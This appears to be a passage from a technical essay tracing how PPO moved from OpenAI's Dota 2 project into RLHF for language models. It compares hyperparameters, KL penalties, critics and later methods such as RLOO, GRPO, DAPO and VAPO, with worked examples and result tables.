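Radford is another likely part of the explanation. He co-wrote the PPO paper and Baselines, was the first author of the GPT-2 paper, and then co-wrote the first paper to train GPT-2 with PPO. A team that included him hardly needed to learn about PPO from the Dota project. Still, author lists don't show who suggested using PPO, and Radford may have had nothing to do with it.

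PPO's small steps also suit a pretrained language model. A Dota agent starts from random parameters, so a bad early update destroys little, but a bad update to GPT-2 could destroy abilities that took a long time to learn. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network because, in a shared network, the critic's early updates could partly destroy the language model's pretrained abilities.

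However, this is a weaker explanation of why OpenAI chose PPO than of why PPO worked. TRPO also takes small steps, and its trouble with shared networks no longer mattered once the policy and critic were separate. PPO's remaining advantage was that it avoids TRPO's second-order calculations, which take a lot of compute, especially in larger networks. Neither argument appears in any of the three methods sections.

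Dota 2 probably still helped indirectly. By September 2019, OpenAI's researchers had seen PPO train for ten months without breaking down, so they had less reason to look for another algorithm. This is a reasonable guess, but the papers don't confirm it. If Dota 2 had failed, the language researchers would quite possibly have used PPO anyway.

### People and confidence in scale

Dota's influence on language models is easier to see in the people who built them, some of whom had learned to run very large training jobs on the game. Berner, Gray, Hesse and Ilya Sutskever were authors of both the Dota paper and the GPT-3 paper of 2020. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who had measured the gradient noise in Dota's training from outside the team, were also authors of the GPT-3 paper.

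Dota 2 may also have given OpenAI confidence in scale. Berner and colleagues called scaling up existing methods the "key ingredient" of their success, and OpenAI had made a similar argument when it introduced the five-player team in June 2018. But OpenAI's language work was growing at the same time: it published its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. Each project could have encouraged the other, and both could have followed from a belief in scale that OpenAI's leaders already held.

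The human-feedback papers also showed that the choice of reward could matter more than a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in parameters. In their best-known results, a small model trained with good feedback beat a much larger one trained without it. Scale still helped among models trained with feedback, as the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer did better than the smaller one.

Hesse is the clearest link between Dota and human feedback. He worked on Baselines, Dota and GPT-3, and also co-wrote WebGPT, which used human feedback to train a model to answer questions using a web browser. The show notes for Schulman's interview on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, list Hesse as a WebGPT author.

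The same list includes Schulman, Jacob Hilton and Karl Cobbe, who together had worked out how PPO could learn from older data. Schulman and Hilton also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Much of OpenAI's knowledge of PPO therefore reached the language projects through people who studied the algorithm, rather than through the Dota team.

Schulman later led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, writing for the University of California. Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits him with leading ChatGPT's creation. By then, the main inventor of PPO was in charge of the company's most important use of human feedback, which further supports the idea that PPO spread at OpenAI because its inventors worked there.

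Another researcher, Ashvin Nair, was an intern at OpenAI in 2017 and later worked on reinforcement learning for GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. His internship fell during the Dota period, but he didn't necessarily work on that project. He thinks most reinforcement learning research between 2017 and 2022 didn't pan out because the field had overfitted, tuning its methods too closely to the problems it was using. On that view, the reasoning models were more a new start with the same basic idea than a continuation of the earlier work.

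### What OpenAI uses now

OpenAI continued to use PPO after InstructGPT. In the system card of its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, the company named PPO as the algorithm it had used to fine-tune GPT-4. Latent Space makes clear that reinforcement learning remained important for GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3, but not whether OpenAI kept PPO, changed parts of it or replaced it.

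OpenAI may no longer use PPO in its 2017 form. Researchers elsewhere have often dropped the critic, or value function, as in GRPO. Schulman, who had left OpenAI and was by then at another AI company, Thinking Machines, discussed why value functions are currently unpopular in reinforcement learning in an interview summarized by the news aggregator daily.dev. OpenAI Five needed its critic to connect an action with rewards minutes later. A language model that gets one score for a complete answer can often be trained without one, so OpenAI may have had good reason to drop it too.

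## Which PPO practices carried over to language models, and which did not?

OpenAI's language researchers first took PPO from a public code library and kept most of its default settings. But writing text differs from playing Dota 2 in ways that affect the algorithm, and researchers have since replaced some parts of PPO and debated whether others are necessary.

### Writing as a control problem

For a language model, the state at each step is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the only uncertainty is in which tokens the model chooses. In Dota 2, the next state also depends on five opponents.

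Episodes are also much shorter. A Dota 2 game takes about 20,000 steps, while the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' project had at most 48 tokens. The reward model scores only the finished text, so its score arrives with the last token. Each token also brings a small reward or penalty from the KL term:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the language model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. Its average over the texts the trained model writes is never negative, so on average the term is a penalty.

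Suppose β is 0.1, the reward model gives a four-token text a score of 1.5, and the log-ratios are 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Token | Log-ratio | KL term | Score | Reward | Total from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | – | −0.02 | 1.40 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.01 | – | +0.01 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | – | −0.05 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The rewards add up to 1.40, which is the score minus 0.1 times the sum of the log-ratios. The totals in the last column are nearly equal, so the rewards give almost no information about which token was responsible for the score. In PPO, the critic has to estimate that.

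PPO's clip limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the current batch, and that version changes every round. The KL term also limits how far the model can drift over the whole of training, because it always compares the model with the same reference model.

### The settings side by side

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's summarization project with Pythia, a family of open language models. They followed Stiennon and colleagues' PPO settings except for the learning rate. The Dota 2 column gives the settings that Berner and colleagues used for Rerun:

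| Practice | Dota 2 (Rerun) | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Clip limit ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.9993, later 0.99963 | 1 |
| Uses of each sample | 1.0–1.1 | 4 |
| Batch | 983,040 timesteps | 512 summaries, at most 27,136 tokens |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01, later 0.001 | none listed |
| KL penalty β | none | 0.05 |
| Critic | shares most of its network with the policy | separate network, copied from the reward model |
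| Reward scale | divided by a running standard deviation | shifted so that human summaries average 0 |

The clip limit and λ are the same in both columns, but this is weak evidence that those values are best for text, because the language projects largely reused earlier settings.

### Clipping and repeated passes

In Dota 2, the policy could take dozens of gradient steps between generating a sample and first training on it, so the ratio between new and old probabilities had often moved away from 1 by then. Huang and colleagues trained a language model on summaries it had just written, making four passes over each batch with one gradient step per pass. Every ratio was exactly 1 at the first step, so clipping could affect only the other three.

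This works only if the model gives the same text the same probabilities each time. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would change those probabilities, so Huang and colleagues turned it off.

In Dota 2, reusing samples this much made each update less useful. But in RLHF, a large model has to generate each new text one token at a time and another large model has to score it, so reusing each text more may be worthwhile even if some updates are inefficient.

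### Discounting

Discounting reduces the noise from rewards thousands of steps away. There is little reason to discount when a response has at most 48 tokens and receives a single score, and RLHF normally sets γ to 1.

λ still reduces the score's weight in the advantages of earlier tokens. With λ = 0.95, the temporal-difference error at the end of a 48-token summary has a weight of 0.95⁴⁷, or about 0.09, in the first token's advantage, and the rest of the credit has to come from the critic's value estimates.

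Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether this helps by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with λ and was highest at 1, where the estimate uses the actual rewards through to the end. For short answers, avoiding the critic's errors apparently mattered more than reducing noise.

### From an entropy bonus to a KL penalty

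Many PPO programs include an *entropy* bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probabilities more widely across actions. In small Dota 2 experiments, Berner and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.01 worked best. Agents still learned without the bonus, but more slowly. A much larger bonus made their actions too random, and they did far worse.

A language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Rewarding variety alone would encourage nonsense. The KL penalty avoids this, as one can see by splitting it into two parts:

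$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\right]$$

The first part, with the entropy H, is an entropy bonus, and the second rewards tokens that are likely under the reference model. Together they encourage variety mainly where the reference model's own writing was varied. They replace the separate entropy bonus and also help preserve the reference model's behaviour. A Dota agent doesn't need that, since it starts from random parameters and has no earlier behaviour worth preserving.

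The penalty isn't always strong enough. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. At 85, the penalty was 0.05 × 85 = 4.25 points, but the reward model's scores had risen by more than that. PPO had increased the total reward, as it was designed to, but the summaries were terrible. Whole sentences were run together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

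### The scale of rewards

PPO's critic learns more easily if rewards stay within a steady range. The Dota 2 project divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. In RLHF, the reward model's scores have no natural zero, so Huang and colleagues shifted them so that the human-written summaries had an average score of 0.

They also tested *reward whitening*, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Models trained this way wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons. When the summaries were of similar length, whitening made little difference to how often they won.

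Training on text also needed a rule with no counterpart in the Dota settings. The reward model had learned to score a summary only at its end marker, so its scores for unfinished summaries were meaningless. Huang and colleagues gave unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, which also taught the language model to finish within the length limit.

### Do short answers need PPO at all?

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO solves problems that hardly arise in RLHF. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients should be less noisy than those of an agent that starts from random parameters. Large, destructive updates should also be rare.

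They have good evidence that clipping was mostly unnecessary in their experiments. It applied less than 5% of the time on average in all their combinations of model and dataset, and removing it made no meaningful difference to the reward. Clipping was important in the original PPO paper's robotics tasks, where training without any restraint on the ratio had worked much worse.

They then removed the critic too. Since only the finished text gets a real score, they treated the whole text as one action and used REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE makes a text more likely if its reward is above a baseline, and they used the average of past rewards as that baseline. In their preferred version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others.

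Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. For the last answer, the baseline is the mean of the other three rewards, (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2, so its advantage is 4. The other answers have advantages of −2.67, −1.33 and 0. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. PPO can require four large models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic), but RLOO needs only the first three because it has no critic.

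Ahmadian and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to the original ones in the datasets. "Policy gradient" in the table means PPO without the clip or the ratio and with λ at 1, but still with a learned baseline:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
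| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The simpler methods beat PPO in every comparison, but the size of the gap is less convincing. On dialogue with Llama, the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the plain policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO. That PPO run had evidently gone wrong, and better tuning might have prevented it.

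The results for summaries are similar. Huang and colleagues also trained Pythia models of 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's summarization data, and their best PPO model beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. This is close to RLOO's 77.9%, although the two projects used different judges, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The safest conclusion is that simpler methods can match PPO on short answers with fewer resources, without being much better.

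Some researchers drop reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, DPO scored 66.6% on summaries, slightly worse than PPO, and 39.0% and 61.9% on dialogue, much better than PPO. Huang and colleagues found that the preferences implied by a DPO model were less accurate on new comparisons than an ordinary reward model's, at all three model sizes they tried.

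### Long answers without a critic

Reasoning models changed the problem again, because their answers can run to thousands of tokens and a program usually checks only the final result, scoring it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

The best-known method for training them is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its R1 model. GRPO keeps PPO's clip but, like RLOO, replaces the critic with a comparison of several answers. It subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. In the example above, the average is 3, so the differences before division are −2, −1, 0 and 3, which are three-quarters of RLOO's advantages.

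PPO's clip sets a limit relative to a token's old probability, so rare choices that might lead to better reasoning become more likely only slowly. In long training runs, the model may then settle into a narrow way of answering, a problem called *entropy collapse*.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised only the upper limit, and *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did the same, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28. Both papers kept the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities towards zero, and the model would then hardly ever try them again. If each round moved a token's probability exactly to the limit, a rise from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 rounds with the old upper limit of 1.2 and 16 with 1.28. The looser upper limit thus serves some of the purpose of the entropy bonus in Dota.

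DAPO also gives every token in the batch the same weight in the loss. Earlier programs averaged the loss within each answer and then across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer had a hundredth of the influence of a token in a 100-token answer. This made bad patterns in long answers hard to correct.

### Repairing the critic

Comparing whole answers gives every token the same credit, even if one wrong step spoiled an otherwise good solution. A critic could in principle identify that step. Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, argued that critics had failed on long answers because researchers trained them badly.

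One cause was starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, a practice inherited from summarization. The reward model learned to score only complete texts, and its outputs at earlier tokens tend to be far too low. In an example from Huang and colleagues, one of their reward models outputs −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end. A critic copied from this model starts about 5.5 points too low at the first token. As its predictions rise towards the real score, GAE credits the tokens along the way for the increase, whether or not they were good.

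Summarization worked despite this, perhaps because the texts were so short, but the errors accumulate over a long answer. Yue and colleagues therefore trained the critic for 50 steps on answers from a fixed policy and the actual results of those answers before training the policy.

They also gave the critic and the policy different values of λ. With λ at 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.006, so the critic would learn almost entirely from its own predictions. They set the critic's λ to 1, which makes the actual result its target at every token. For the policy, they made λ depend on the length l of the answer:

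$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This formula gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights fade over about 5% of the answer, whatever its length. The result still has almost no direct weight at the first tokens, so the method depends on an accurate critic, as OpenAI Five did.

VAPO combines these three changes with DAPO's two and two more. One is to sample 16 answers to each of 512 questions instead of one answer to each of 8,192. The other is an extra loss that makes the model imitate its own correct answers. Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and removed each change in turn. The scores are percentages on AIME24, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

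| Method | AIME24 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's result) | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| – without training the critic first | 11 |
| – without separate values of λ | 33 |
| – without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| – without the higher upper clip limit | 46 |
| – without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| – without imitating correct answers | 54 |
| – without several answers per question | 55 |

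Ordinary PPO failed completely. Its critic collapsed, and the model's answers became short and skipped the reasoning. Training the critic first made the largest difference of any single change, 49 points, so the critic's bad start explains most of PPO's failure here. Fixing that alone would not have been enough, because each of the next three changes was worth at least 14 points.

The comparison with DAPO is less clear, because VAPO's 10-point lead includes the effect of imitating correct answers as well as any effect of the critic. Without that imitation, VAPO scored 54, only 4 points above DAPO. Yue and colleagues did not report VAPO with its critic replaced by a group average, which would have shown how much the critic contributed. Several of them, including Yue, had also worked on DAPO, so they had little reason to make it look bad. They report that three runs of the full method all peaked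 at 60 to 61, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 project, kept PPO's critic but estimated advantages from the actual results rather than with GAE's decaying weights. It did about as well as GRPO and DAPO. This result shows that a critic need not ruin training on long answers, but it gives little reason to spend compute on one.

### The clip and the critic in 2026

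The case for keeping PPO's clip is stronger now than it seemed in 2024, when Ahmadian and colleagues found the clip unnecessary if the model changed slowly and the data were nearly fresh. Asynchronous systems train on text generated by earlier versions of the model, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) keeps the clip for these systems but adjusts it.

The critic remains out of favour, as Schulman has acknowledged. VAPO showed that a well-trained critic can work on long mathematical answers, but *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists VAPO's critic accuracy, exploration and performance on unfamiliar problems as open issues.

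Longer tasks could make critics attractive again. GRPO and RLOO need several complete attempts at the same task before any of them can be evaluated. This takes little compute for a mathematics problem but a lot for a programming task that lasts hours, and a single score is then the only feedback on a very large number of decisions. With a critic, a model could start learning from a task before finishing it, as OpenAI Five did.
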